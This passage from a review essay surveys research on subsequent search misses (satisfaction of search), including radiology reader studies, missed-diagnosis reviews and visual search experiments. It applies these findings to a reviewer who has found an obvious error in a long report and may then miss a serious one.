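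Whether the new estimate changes her decision depends on her starting estimate. Both 30% and 56% are far above Lijo's break-even rate of 4.5%, so a full check is worthwhile either way. If the chance of a serious flaw had started at 2%, the same evidence would raise it to 5.8%, and she would need to fully check a report she could otherwise have reasonably approved unchecked.

The argument depends on the two kinds of flaw tending to occur together. If obvious flaws were equally common in documents with and without a serious one, finding the wrong date wouldn't change the chance that the dose was wrong too. Finding one flaw can even make another less likely. If a colleague has said that something in the report looks off, the wrong date would explain the remark, making it weaker evidence that anything else is wrong. Doctors often face this situation, as with the child's sore elbow.

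Ferguson's formulas cover all three possibilities. The table uses them to show how many errors a reviewer should expect to remain when documents average two errors each and she has so far had a 50% chance of catching each error.

| How errors are spread across documents | None found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document has exactly two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors fall at random, at the same rate in every document | 1 | 1 | 1 |
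| Some documents are much worse than others | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

When errors fall at random (a Poisson distribution), the number found does not help predict how many remain. *Stopping rules for proofreading*, a 1989 paper by Ferguson and J. P. Hardwick, shows that the best plan in that case is a fixed number of readings, regardless of how many errors are found. When some documents are much worse than others, a reviewer should search longer after each find. The minute-by-minute rule can then make her stop slightly too soon, because it ignores the chance that another find would justify continuing.

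People do take into account how targets are distributed across displays, though imperfectly. Cain, Vul and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search*, compared human searchers with an ideal forager. The overall prevalence of targets was the same for every group of searchers, but the number in each display followed a different pattern for each group. People searched for longer when they expected more targets, and they adjusted their expectations during each search. According to Duke Today (2012), the university's news site, people who had learned from their displays to expect few targets were more likely to quit after one find.

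Participants also behaved as if the targets were spread more evenly than they were. A document reviewer with the same bias would treat the wrong date as a single error in an otherwise average report, even if reports with wrong dates tended to have errors throughout.

Hartzell's experiment suggests that expectations also affect where people look. Thirty-six students learned which colored letters tended to appear after a circle or a square, then searched for one or two targets among 32 letters. When the shape and the first find together made a second target seem unlikely, they searched for less time and missed more. They also looked less often at letters in unexpected colors. One belief about what remained could therefore cause both the short searches of early termination and the narrow focus of perceptual set. If the same is true of documents, a reviewer who thinks the wrong date is an isolated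 slip will tend to stop early, while one who takes it as a sign of careless work will keep looking but may look for the wrong kind of error.

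## Radiology reader studies and reviews of missed diagnoses

Radiologists began running experiments on subsequent search misses twenty years before psychologists did. Most of the radiology experiments come from one group, led by Kevin Berbaum at the University of Iowa. They are reader studies, in which radiologists interpret images whose abnormalities the experimenters already know. Hospitals have also reviewed their own missed diagnoses. These reviews deal with real patients, but they are much worse than reader studies at showing what caused a miss.

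### The same film with and without a nodule

For their 1990 experiment, Berbaum's group made a second version of each chest X-ray by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot that can be lung cancer. The nodule never overlapped the real abnormality, which was identical in both versions. Readers interpreted both versions, and the researchers scored only the readers' reports about the real abnormality. In the AI-written report, the nodule corresponds to the wrong date and the real abnormality to the unit error.

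This design counts every film, so it avoids the biased calculation described earlier. But it measures the effect of the nodule being present, whether or not the reader found it.

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal film more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The average area fell when the films had nodules (t = 2.364, p = .025). Pooling all the readers into one curve made the drop less certain (t = 1.573, p = .080). These p-values match one-sided tests with seven degrees of freedom, as expected with eight readers. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the nodule helps, would double them to about .05 and .16, so this founding experiment alone is fairly weak evidence.

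Later experiments with more readers found the effect again. In a reanalysis of two early film experiments, Berbaum and Krupinski calculated that readers reported 59.7% of the real abnormalities on films without a nodule and 51.9% on films with one, a difference of roughly one extra miss for every 13 abnormalities.

Something other than an abnormality may also draw a radiologist's attention away. In some abdominal examinations, patients receive a contrast material that makes the bowel stand out. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* that radiologists then report fewer of the abnormalities outside the bowel, even though these are visible without the contrast material. This can happen when the radiologist has found nothing wrong in the bowel, so it is not clearly a subsequent search miss.

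### Do readers stop early?

*Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) reported the first test of whether readers stop searching early after finding one abnormality. It used ten readers, and a typical reading took 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule at 18 seconds, found the real abnormality at 25 seconds and made false reports at 33 seconds. They spent the same total time on films with two lesions, one or none. A reader who found the nodule at 18 seconds therefore searched for nearly half a minute more, but was still more likely to miss the other abnormality.

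The researchers had to interrupt the search to get these timings, and the interruptions made readers less accurate. An experiment that asks document reviewers to log the exact moment of each find could have the same problem.

Samuel (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, recorded the eye movements of eight radiologists, who spent less time on films with more than one abnormality. The study is a poor test of whether readers chose to stop early, because each reading was limited to 30 seconds, well below the 46 seconds that readers took in 1991. Adamo and colleagues point out that readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. The difference in average time must therefore have come from the fewer than 20% of readings that ended sooner.

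The evidence of shorter searching is better for examinations with several images. In *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries missed*, Berbaum (2001) reported that radiologists reading a series of X-rays from an injured patient spent less time on the later ones when the first showed a fracture. But Berbaum and Krupinski found no difference in viewing time on single digital chest X-rays (P = .58).

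These results suggest that after finding one abnormality, readers usually spend the normal amount of time on a single film but may hurry through the rest of a longer examination. A 30-page report is more like the longer examination. But hurrying may not cause the misses, because in the 2001 experiment readers had looked at the fractures they missed, even though they spent less time on the films containing them.

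### Most missed abnormalities had been looked at

In Samuel's experiment, the readers' eyes had landed on about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Readers detected fewer nodules when the film also showed a real abnormality (P < .005), but the nodules did not make them any worse at detecting the real abnormalities. The Iowa results were the reverse, with an added nodule making readers miss the real abnormality. The difference is probably because Samuel's nodules were subtle and the real abnormalities were obvious. If so, the effect depends on which abnormality is easier to see. An obvious wrong date could then make a reviewer miss a subtle unit error, but we should not expect a subtle unit error to make a reviewer miss an obvious wrong date.

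Samuel also found that readers looked for a long time at nodules they missed on otherwise normal films, but only briefly at those they missed on films with an obvious abnormality. This fits the idea that the obvious abnormality takes attention away from everything else.

A larger group of readers did not show this pattern. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists reading ten chest X-rays, each with and without a nodule. Readers who missed the real abnormality when a nodule was present had looked at it for 9.4 seconds, and readers who reported it when there was no nodule had looked at it for 9.5 seconds. The nodule did not seem to reduce the time readers spent looking at the abnormality.

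A gaze of nine seconds is far above any cut-off for a decision error, but a radiologist can look at part of a chest image for nine seconds while thinking about a rib. The cut-off is also uncertain. Taylor gives 0.48 seconds, about half the value that other researchers use, so whether a miss after a gaze of 0.7 seconds counts as a decision error depends on which cut-off is used.

To get around this, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 2000) had 20 readers think aloud over 58 chest X-rays. The readers said what they were looking at and what seemed suspicious, and separately listed what they would put in a report. Judging by their comments, in most of the misses caused by the nodule they had failed to recognize the abnormality, rather than noticed it and rejected it. The nodule caused fewer misses than usual, possibly because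 talking made the readers more systematic, so the misses that thinking aloud prevented may have been of a different kind.

The result for single films may not carry over to larger amounts of material. Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, tracked radiologists' eyes as they scrolled through chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. They found that the radiologists had often never looked at the lesions they missed. The researchers suggest that someone who pauses on a slice may overestimate how much of it she has searched. A document reviewer could easily make the same mistake about page 21, because having a page on the screen for two minutes feels much like checking it.

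### Injured patients, and how serious the first find is

Studies of injured patients are especially relevant to long documents because the fractures are on separate images. Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994), in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, built 65 simulated patients, each by combining X-rays of several people that looked as if they belonged to one person. In 46 of these patients, one film showed a subtle fracture. The researchers then swapped one of the normal films for a film with another fracture. Readers were less accurate at detecting the subtle fracture in the cases where they had reported the added one, but the effect was not significant across all cases.

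The next question was whether a serious first injury does more harm than a minor one. The answers conflict.

| Study | Readers | First injury | Did readers detect fewer subtle fractures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berbaum, 2001 | 10 radiologists | Minor limb fracture | No |
| Berbaum, 2001 | 10 radiologists | Major fracture | Yes |
| 2007 | 12 radiology readers | Minor limb fracture | Yes (P < .01) |
| 2007 | 12 other radiology readers | Severe neck or pelvic fracture, usually on CT | No |
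| 2007 | 17 orthopedic readers | Severe neck or pelvic fracture, usually on CT | No |
| 2012 | 24 participants | Major injury on X-ray | No |
| 2016 | 20 radiologists | Severe neck injury in the same CT scan | Not significantly (P = .07) |

In a 2001 experiment, detecting one fracture made readers miss others only when the detected fracture was major. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007) found the opposite. The later experiment deserves more weight because it used 70 simulated patients, compared with ten in the earlier one.

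The 2007 experiment may have been flawed because it showed the severe injuries mostly on CT scans and the subtle fractures on ordinary X-rays, and the effect may not carry over from one kind of image to another. In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues therefore showed the severe injuries on X-rays too, and still found no effect. In a conference paper with the same design and result, *Satisfaction of search errors detecting subtle fractures diminish* (2012), they concluded that the severity of the first fracture does not determine whether readers miss the next.

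Schartz, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma in CT*, then put both injuries in the same scan. They paired 35 scans of severely injured necks with similar scans of uninjured necks, and added the same simulated minor fracture to both scans in 16 of the pairs. Readers did slightly worse on the injured necks, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it was no larger than the drop found after minor injuries in other experiments. The paired scans came from different people, so they were less closely matched than those in the nodule experiments.

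The 2007 result also fits poorly with the perceptual set account. Adamo and colleagues describe the 2001 result as possible support for that account, because a minor first fracture resembles a subtle second one and should make it easier to find. In the larger 2007 experiment, minor first fractures were the ones that made the second fracture harder to detect.

Finding a severe injury may interfere less with the rest of the search because it gives the radiologist a reason to search harder. A broken pelvis shows that the accident was violent and that other bones are probably broken, while a hairline fracture in a finger does not. This is speculation, but it matches the earlier argument that finding one error can be evidence of more. If it is right, a reviewer who sees a small town's population given as nine billion might become more careful, while one who sees a slightly wrong date would not.

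### Reluctance to report

The 2015 chest study by Berbaum and Krupinski changed how researchers understood the effect of adding a nodule. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. About half the images contained another abnormality, such as a broken rib, a hernia or an enlarged heart.

Readers reported 46.7% of these abnormalities when there was no nodule and 39.5% when there was one, a drop of about seven percentage points that is close to the drop in the old film experiments. But they also made fewer false reports of other abnormalities, down from 17.4% to 11.6%. To compare accuracy fairly, the researchers estimated detection at a fixed false-report rate of 10%, and found that readers would detect about 33% of the abnormalities with or without the nodule. This is a Type II effect, in which readers become more reluctant to report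 abnormalities but no less accurate.

False reports also fell in the early film experiments, from 32.8% without a nodule to 24.7% with one. Accuracy fell as well, most clearly in the reports that readers made with the most confidence. Among these, correct reports fell from 44.3% to 38.9% of the abnormalities, while false reports did not fall (4.3% without a nodule and 5.3% with one). If readers had only become more reluctant to report abnormalities, both would have fallen.

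The difference matters for document review. If a reviewer has only become reluctant to report her doubts, she might catch the unit error by reporting more of them. This won't help if she can no longer tell that a dose is wrong.

In some experiments an added abnormality made no difference. Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, reversed the usual roles by making nodules the targets that readers might miss and other abnormalities the additions. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. They detected nodules no less accurately when the scan also showed another abnormality, but this may be because they found so few nodules in the first place that their hit rate had little room to fall.

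The same readers did much better in a later session where none of the scans contained other abnormalities. Watching for many kinds of abnormality seems to have hurt their performance more than the presence of another abnormality in a particular scan did. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since they had read these scans before. Still, a reviewer told to check a report for everything may miss the unit error because she is watching for many kinds of error. An experimenter who compared her with someone told to check only the units could mistake the difference for a subsequent search miss.

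### Mammograms

Radiologists fail to report 10% to 30% of breast cancers in screening each year, yet nobody had looked for subsequent search misses in breast images until the virtual mammogram study of 2023. Adamo and colleagues recruited 34 people with breast imaging experience at a radiology conference and 42 undergraduates with none. Each participant viewed 52 computer-generated images and clicked on anything that looked like a lesion. Fifteen of the images had two lesions, 30 had one and seven had none.

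The gap between detection of single lesions and second lesions was about the same for experienced readers and students. The experienced readers were also no better than the students at finding single lesions, so the similar gap may not mean that experience gives no protection. Both groups clicked on healthy tissue in more than half of the single-lesion images. All the masses in the experiment were identical, as were all the calcifications, so students could learn exactly what to look for in a few practice trials, and radiologists' knowledge of how much real lesions vary was of little use. The researchers suggest that experienced readers might do better on real mammograms.

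Participants also spent about 2.6 seconds less searching for each additional lesion in an image. This is weak evidence of early stopping, since anyone who had found two lesions knew there were no more.

Experience did make a difference in a more recent experiment. In *Comparing the subsequent search miss effect between mammography and tomosynthesis*, Eich, Rakusen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. They tracked the eyes of novices and experts searching virtual images for up to two masses. Novices showed the effect with both kinds of image, but experts showed it only with ordinary mammograms.

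Slices remove much of the overlapping tissue that hides a mass, so the effect may shrink when the second target is easier to see. Samuel's finding that detection fell only for subtle abnormalities supports this. But an effect that is statistically significant for one kind of image and not for another may still be about the same size in both. Both targets were also masses, so they may have been about equally easy to find, which is when the usual calculation exaggerates the effect most.

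The eye movements showed a drawback of slices. On ordinary mammograms, most subsequent search misses involved a mass that the person had looked at for less than a second. With tomosynthesis, people more often never looked at the mass. Slices make each lesion clearer but give people more to search, as did the chest CT scans that Drew and colleagues studied. For reviewers of long documents, the two most reassuring X-ray findings may be that people keep searching and that they do look at what they miss, but both findings come mainly from single images.

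### Reviews of missed diagnoses

In a reader study, researchers can show radiologists the same abnormality with and without another one. Someone reviewing old cases has only the image that the patient actually had. If a radiologist found a broken wrist and missed a broken rib, the reviewer cannot find out whether the same radiologist would have seen the broken rib if the wrist had been intact.

Case reviews can show how often radiologists miss things. Taylor's department reviewed more than 477,000 cases and found 11,346 (2.4%) in which the radiologist's report did not match a later look at the images and the patient's outcome. In *Whole Body MDCT in Patients with Multiple Trauma* (2007), Koerner, Krotz and colleagues found that the first reading of whole-body CT scans overlooked clinically relevant lesions in about 5% of patients with multiple injuries. A second reading could have identified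 93.8% of the overlooked lesions, so most were visible, at least to someone looking again. But we can't tell from this whether another injury had distracted the first reader.

Health Imaging's *3 factors that lead to missed injuries in multi-trauma CT patients* describes a review by Banaste and colleagues in which radiologists missed 8.8% of injuries. Having more than two injured body parts was one of the factors that predicted a missed injury, and the researchers mention satisfaction of search as a possible explanation.

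Patients with more injuries are more likely to have one missed because there are more to miss. Suppose radiologists miss each injury 8.8% of the time, regardless of what else they find. A patient with one injury then has an 8.8% chance of a missed injury, but a patient with five has a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵). Comparing the miss rate per injury would remove this problem but not the others. In Banaste's data, the number of injuries was closely tied to their severity, and doctors may have less time to read a badly injured patient's scans.

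Taylor cites another review, by Ashman and colleagues, that seems to show the effect more directly. In bone X-rays with several abnormalities, radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. These were not matched images, and the comparison is misleading if "first" means whichever abnormality the radiologist found first. Suppose each patient has two abnormalities, and radiologists find each one 53% of the time, whether or not they find the other. They will find at least one in 78% of patients (1 − 0.47²) but both in only 28% (0.53²), so detection appears to drop after the first finding even though that finding had no effect on the second. If "first" instead means the most obvious abnormality, the others would have lower detection rates because they are harder to see.

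The figure that writers quote most readily has similar limits. Adamo and colleagues write that the effect can account for "up to one-third of certain radiological reading errors", citing a 1997 article by Anbari and West. The reference list of a handbook chapter, *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018), gives that article's full title as *Cervical spine trauma radiography: sources of false-negative diagnoses*. The figure therefore comes from missed diagnoses on X-rays of injured necks and does not measure the effect across radiology as a whole.

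Even for neck injuries, one-third is best treated as an upper limit, because a reviewer of old cases can count the misses in which the radiologist had found another injury, but some of those would have happened anyway. In the reanalyzed film experiments, readers missed 48.1% of the real abnormalities when a nodule was present and 40.3% when it was absent. A reviewer who saw only the films with nodules might attribute all of those misses to the nodule, when it accounted for 7.8 of the 48.1 percentage points, or about one in six of the misses.

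## Laboratory search experiments

Radiologists are scarce and busy, and no two patients are alike, so a radiology experiment rarely has more than about twenty readers or many closely matched images. Psychologists replaced the X-rays with letters on a screen, which almost anyone can search after a few minutes of practice. This let them choose how visible each target was and how often two appeared together. But searching for letters is very different from reading a chest film, and even more different from checking a report. Hollingworth tried to close part of that gap with the forest experiment, published in August 2026.

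### Letters on a screen

The standard display has 25 small shapes, one or two of which may be perfect Ts. People click on each T they find and press the space bar when they think they have finished. They usually have up to 15 seconds to search.

Some Ts are dark and some are faint. In Adamo's version, only 5% of the non-targets were dark, so a display with two targets had about two dark shapes, including the dark T. People usually found the dark T first because there were so few dark shapes to check, whereas the faint T was one of more than twenty faint shapes.

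Fleck and colleagues ran their ten experiments to find out which conditions make people miss a second target. These misses depended on how common each kind of target was, on pressure from time limits and rewards, and on how many targets people expected. They occurred when searchers had come to think a particular kind of target was unlikely, and when they were under pressure to work efficiently. Both conditions could easily apply to a document reviewer, since most of the doses she checks are right and she has other reports waiting.

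These experiments came before the biased scoring rule, but Cain and colleagues note that each group had only ten people. An experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only a large effect, so where the effect seemed absent, it may just have been smaller.

A similar effect had appeared outside radiology much earlier. *Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research*, by Clark, Cain and colleagues, describes a 1995 experiment in which Chan and Courtney showed people a row of shapes for a quarter of a second and asked whether it contained any Os among the Xs. When there were two Os, people reported the inner O more often than when it appeared alone, and the outer O less often than when it appeared alone. They barely had time to move their eyes once, so they can't have missed the outer O by ending their search early, and the two Os must have competed for attention.

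In a 2002 follow-up by the same group, a hard-to-spot target interfered with an easy one more than the easy one interfered with it. Samuel found the opposite with chest X-rays. The 2002 result is a reason not to assume that only obvious errors can hide others.

Knowing that there may be a second target can also make a search less efficient. Körner and Gilchrist compared searches of identical displays, each with one target, under two conditions. In one, people knew that a display had either no target or one, and in the other, that it had one or two. When there might be two, they looked back more often at shapes they had already checked, even before they had found anything. The suggested explanation is that they had reserved some of their memory for a second target. This is not a subsequent search miss, because it wasn't caused by finding a target, but a reviewer who expects many errors may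 lose efficiency in a similar way from page 1.

### Where people looked

In 2013, Matthew Cain, Adamo and Stephen Mitroff tracked people's eye movements during the letter task and used them to classify the misses. In 55.2% of subsequent search misses, according to Adamo, people never looked at the second T. In about 20%, they looked at it after finding the first T but did not report it.

The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues gives a higher figure for the same study, saying that people looked at the second T in about half of the misses. That figure probably includes misses that the study put in other categories. *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, for example, lists depleted working memory and poor strategy as causes separate from recognition and decision errors. By either figure, people never looked at roughly half of the missed Ts, compared with about a tenth of the missed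 abnormalities in Samuel's X-rays.

Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a T could be anywhere on the screen. A T is also easy to recognize once someone looks straight at it, which isn't true of a faint nodule. Errors in documents probably vary in the same way. A reviewer who misses a misspelled heading may well have skipped it, but she can read a whole sentence containing the wrong unit and still think it is right.

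Very few of the misses came from people who stopped searching as soon as they found the first T. This rules out only the most extreme form of early termination, though reviewers of the field have treated it as evidence against early termination in general.

Looking back at the first T was associated with missing the second more often. This fits the idea that a target continues to take up attention after it is found, although people who struggle to keep track of a display might both look back more and miss more.

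### Attention just after a find

*Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that finding a target briefly impairs attention. The attentional blink normally appears when an experimenter flashes items one at a time. Adamo and colleagues asked whether people also trigger one themselves when they search a still display at their own pace.

Twenty-eight people searched 250 displays while a camera tracked their eyes. They found the faint T on 85.1% of trials when it was the only target, but on 69.5% when they had found a dark T first. This 15.6-point gap is based on the biased calculation described earlier, but the bias would account for only about five points of it even if people had found both targets, with the faint one first, on every trial that the calculation left out.

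The researchers then analyzed only the trials in which people had looked at both targets. People were less likely to detect the faint T if they looked at it between 135 and 405 milliseconds after leaving the dark one than about a second after (p = .003). Detection was better in the first 135 milliseconds, as it is in the usual attentional blink. Detection also fell as the distance between the two targets increased, but the targets were at most a few inches apart on a screen, so we can't infer much about errors eighteen pages apart.

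A blink this short cannot explain most of the effect unless people keep looking back at the first target. In a larger experiment with the same task, people who found both Ts clicked on the second an average of 3.8 seconds after the first, more than three seconds after the blink should have ended.

That larger experiment, also in Adamo's dissertation, tested whether clutter makes the effect worse. Ninety people found the faint T on 93.6% of trials when it was the only target and on 69.7% after finding a dark one. Bias probably accounts for only about two percentage points of this gap. Crowding lowered detection only for second targets. People found 72.4% of second Ts when no other shape was within about three centimeters and 67.5% when two shapes were that close. They found about 94% of single Ts in both cases.

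The researchers concluded that finding one target leaves less attention for picking another out of its surroundings. The detection rate for single targets was so close to 100% that a small effect of clutter might not have shown up, but the size of the drop for second targets is plausible. If documents work the same way, a reviewer who has just found one error would be more likely to miss another in a dense table than in a short paragraph. Adamo also cites experiments in which anxiety, or several displays crowded together like bags on a conveyor belt, increased misses of second targets but not of single targets.

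### Similar targets and expected targets

Experiments with letters are a poor test of perceptual set because every target is a T. Cain, Adamo and Mitroff found no difference between pairs of Ts that pointed the same way and pairs that did not. Fleck and colleagues found subsequent search misses even with two faint Ts, although the effect is easy to overestimate when both targets are equally visible.

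Adam Biggs and colleagues had a much better test in 2015, using data from a baggage-screening game for phones. The game has nearly 100 possible targets, too many for players to keep in mind at once, so the first one they find has more chance to influence what they look for next. The researchers compared pairs of targets by whether they were the same item, the same color or the same category.

Players missed fewer second targets when the two targets were similar in any of these ways, and the reduction was largest when they were identical. Two of the comparisons were clear (p < .01). The third, apparently the one for color, was borderline (p = .06), but a further analysis with more colors gave a clear result (p < .001).

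Reports are more like the baggage game than the letter task, because a report can be wrong in many ways. But each bag in the game takes only seconds to search, so these results do not show that the advantage of similarity would last over many pages.

In *“Satisfaction” in search*, Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes asked people who had found one target whether they expected to find another. According to Adamo and colleagues, people who tended to say yes searched for longer after a find and missed fewer second targets than people who tended to say no. This is a comparison between people, so a general difference in effort could explain some of the result. Someone keen to finish might both say that nothing is left and look less carefully.

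People's expectations of a second target depend partly on how common second targets are. In the blink and clutter experiments, 80% of displays had both Ts, 10% had only the dark one and 10% had only the faint one. If a display had a dark T, there was an eight-in-nine chance that it also had a faint one. Participants could learn this from 25 practice displays with feedback and the 250 displays that followed. They still missed many of the faint Ts, so the effect can occur even when people don't think a second target is unlikely.

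That mix of displays may have exaggerated the effect, however. People knew that every display had at least one target, so they could be certain there was a T to find until they found one, but could reasonably stop after finding a dark T. Some of the 24-point gap in the clutter experiment may therefore come from what people knew about the displays rather than from any effect that finding the first T had on their attention.

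Separately, people can miss more targets when targets are rare. Clark and colleagues' chapter describes a 2005 experiment in which people looked for tools in 2,000 displays, only 20 of which contained one, and missed 30% of the tools. In a later experiment with simple displays, the effect of rarity disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had often seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. With X-rayed luggage, rarity increased misses even when people could correct themselves. An experiment on document review should let people change their answers, as real reviewers can, or it may count slips as failures to notice.

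### When the effect does not appear

Some laboratory experiments have found no effect. In a conference poster, Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010) reported an experiment in which people searched for tools and bottles among other objects. Each display could have neither, one or both. People were no worse at finding one kind of target when the other was also present.

The poster's explanation is that the targets were varied and easy to tell apart from everything else. The second feature seems more likely to have mattered. A tool and a bottle look very different, so perceptual set predicts that finding one makes the other harder to find. If this happened, the effect was too weak to notice among objects that people could identify at a glance.

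Becker and colleagues had students search for an O and a T that were about equally visible, and they also found no effect after correcting for bias. This result and the poster suggest that finding one target interferes most with finding a second when the second is much harder to see than the first. The 2002 result from Chan's group is an exception.

In a document, the equivalent of a tool among other objects might be a blank page or a broken link. A reviewer would probably notice these whatever else she had found. The errors most at risk are those she might miss even if the report had no others, such as the unit error.

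### Faces in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues wanted a task that untrained people could do but that was closer to reading a medical image, so they had people search for faces in scenes. The faces had blurred edges so that people could not spot them by their outlines. An algorithm compared each face with every part of the scene to find places where the face would be hard or easy to see.

Each of the 36 main scenes had three matched versions, and each person saw only one of them, once. The researchers mixed in 24 other scenes, half with one easy face and half with none. People clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence and said whether the face looked happy or angry, then kept searching until they chose to end the trial.

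Sixty people aged 18 to 30 did the task online. Eighteen radiologists did a half-length version at a congress in Vienna in 2023.

| | 60 people online | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Hard faces found when alone in the scene | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard faces found when the scene also had an easy face | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Hard faces found after an easy one | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Expected after an easy one if the first find had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
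| Time before giving up, with no easy face in the scene | 16.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| Time before giving up, after finding only the easy face | 12.8 seconds | 21.2 seconds |

Both groups fell short of the rate expected if the first find had no effect (p = .003 online and p = .013 for the radiologists). The drop looks larger for the radiologists, but each of them saw only six scenes with two faces, and the researchers had calculated that they needed about 40 people. The safest conclusion is that being a radiologist did not protect them from the effect in this task.

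The last two rows show the evidence for early termination. They cover only searches in which people missed the hard face, and for the online group they leave out the time spent clicking and answering questions. On average, people who had found an easy face stopped searching 3.7 seconds sooner than people searching a scene with only a hard face. Because of a programming error, the researchers could not subtract answering time for the radiologists, so the radiologists' 21.2 seconds is probably closer to 17.5 seconds of actual searching.

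Without the subtraction, the time spent on the first find can hide early stopping. With answering time included, the online group spent 16.88 seconds on a scene when they found only the easy face, and 16.90 seconds when they missed a hard face that appeared alone. The equal search times in Berbaum's 1991 test and in Fleck and colleagues' experiments also included the time spent on the first find.

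Hollingworth and colleagues cite a 2013 chest CT experiment by Berbaum's group that measured time more finely and is consistent with the forest result. Adding a nodule did not change total reading time, but readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

A rough calculation suggests that stopping 3.7 seconds earlier could explain nearly the whole drop. If a person has the same chance of spotting a hard face in every second of searching, finding 58.3% of them in 16.5 seconds requires a chance of about 5% per second. At that rate, the person would find about 49% in 12.8 seconds, close to the 48.1% that people actually found with an easy face in the scene. Early stopping would explain less of the drop if people check the most likely places first, because their chance of spotting a face would then be lower in the last few seconds.

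Differences between people support the same conclusion. For each person in the online group, the researchers measured how long they kept searching after finding an easy face in a scene that had no other. Individual averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched for longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), as any careful searcher would. They also showed a smaller subsequent search miss effect (r = −0.32, p = .014), which is more telling. This second correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, though each person's effect was measured very noisily, with only 12 scenes of each kind.

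The experiment did not require participants to search for a set time after a find. If the researchers had kept every scene on the screen for 30 seconds and the effect had disappeared, early stopping would be a much more certain cause. Hollingworth and colleagues also accept that perceptual set and depleted resources may contribute, and their results do not rule out either. But the experiment does establish that people can keep searching for nine seconds after a find and still stop early, which makes the older evidence against early stopping as an explanation much weaker.

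### From forest scenes to long documents

Hollingworth and colleagues list several features of their task that may have encouraged people to stop early. The difficult faces were very hard to see, people could not easily tell when they had searched everything, each search was fairly long, few scenes had two faces, and there was a time limit. Some of these also apply to checking a long report.

The difficulty of the targets makes people miss them. People missed about four in ten of the hard faces even when there was nothing else to find, and serious errors in a fluent report could easily be as hard to catch.

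Reviewing a report also partly lacks a clear end. In the letter task, people took about 0.27 seconds to look at a shape and move to the next, so they could look at all 25 in seven seconds and know that they had finished. A forest has no list of places to check. A report has a last page, but a reviewer who reaches it has only finished reading. She could still compare each dose with its source or redo each calculation, and there is no clear point at which she has checked enough.

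People also don't seem to extend their searches enough when there is more to look at. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes experiments in which people shown more distractors gave up before finding the target instead of searching long enough to stay accurate. Similarly, a reviewer may not spend twice as long on a report that is twice as long.

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. The online group had 30 minutes for 60 scenes and could divide the time as they liked, much as a reviewer divides a day between reports. But they averaged 18.6 seconds a scene, or less than 19 minutes in total, so the limit probably did not affect them much. (The paper gives the time left as 12.8 seconds, probably a slip for minutes.) They may have hurried because they earned a flat eight dollars however long they took. A reviewer paid per report has the same incentive. The radiologists used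 most of their 15 minutes, which may be why the effect looked larger in their group.

The biggest difference is in how finding one target changes the chance that another is present. Of the 60 forest scenes, 36 had an easy face, and 12 of these also had a hard one. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 had a hard one. The chance of a hard face was therefore one in three for someone who had found an easy face and one in two for someone who had found nothing, so it made sense to give up sooner after a find. People got no feedback on the main scenes, but they did on the practice scenes, where a hard face was also less likely when there was an easy one.

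The table compares this with other mixes of targets. The last row uses the earlier example in which obvious and serious flaws tend to occur in the same documents.

| Material | Chance of a hard target when there is an easy one | Chance when there is no easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the blink and clutter experiments | 89% | 100% |
| Faces in the forest | 33% | 50% |
| Letters in Cain and colleagues' 2014 experiments | 67% | 33% |
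| Reports in the earlier example | 56% | 18% |

A find is a reason to search less in the first two rows and more in the last two. If reviewers respond to how errors are distributed, the early stopping seen in the forest might shrink or even reverse when they check reports. If they stop early out of habit, regardless of the chance of another error, they would do the same with reports. This would do more harm, because the reports they abandon would be the ones most likely to contain another error. We cannot tell from the forest experiment which explanation is right. A document experiment should use a mix more like the one in the third row, so that stopping after a find is clearly a mistake.

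As in the virtual mammogram study, people who had found two targets knew there were no more, which a document reviewer can never know.

The forest search was also much shorter than a review. After a find, people in the forest cut their search by 3.7 seconds out of 16.5, or about 22%. If a reviewer cut an hour's work by the same proportion, she would lose 13 minutes, the time she would spend on six to seven pages of a 30-page report. But the reduction might be only a few seconds however long the task is, and then it would hardly matter.

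The position of the obvious flaw should matter too. People found the easy faces after about three seconds, with most of the search still ahead, and a wrong date on page 3 comes at a similar point in a report. If the wrong date were on page 29, a reviewer reading in order would already have passed the unit error on page 21, so stopping early could only keep her from going back. Moving the obvious flaw from the start of a report to the end would therefore be a simple test of whether early stopping makes reviewers miss the serious one.

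## Experiments with written material: typos, program code and scientific papers

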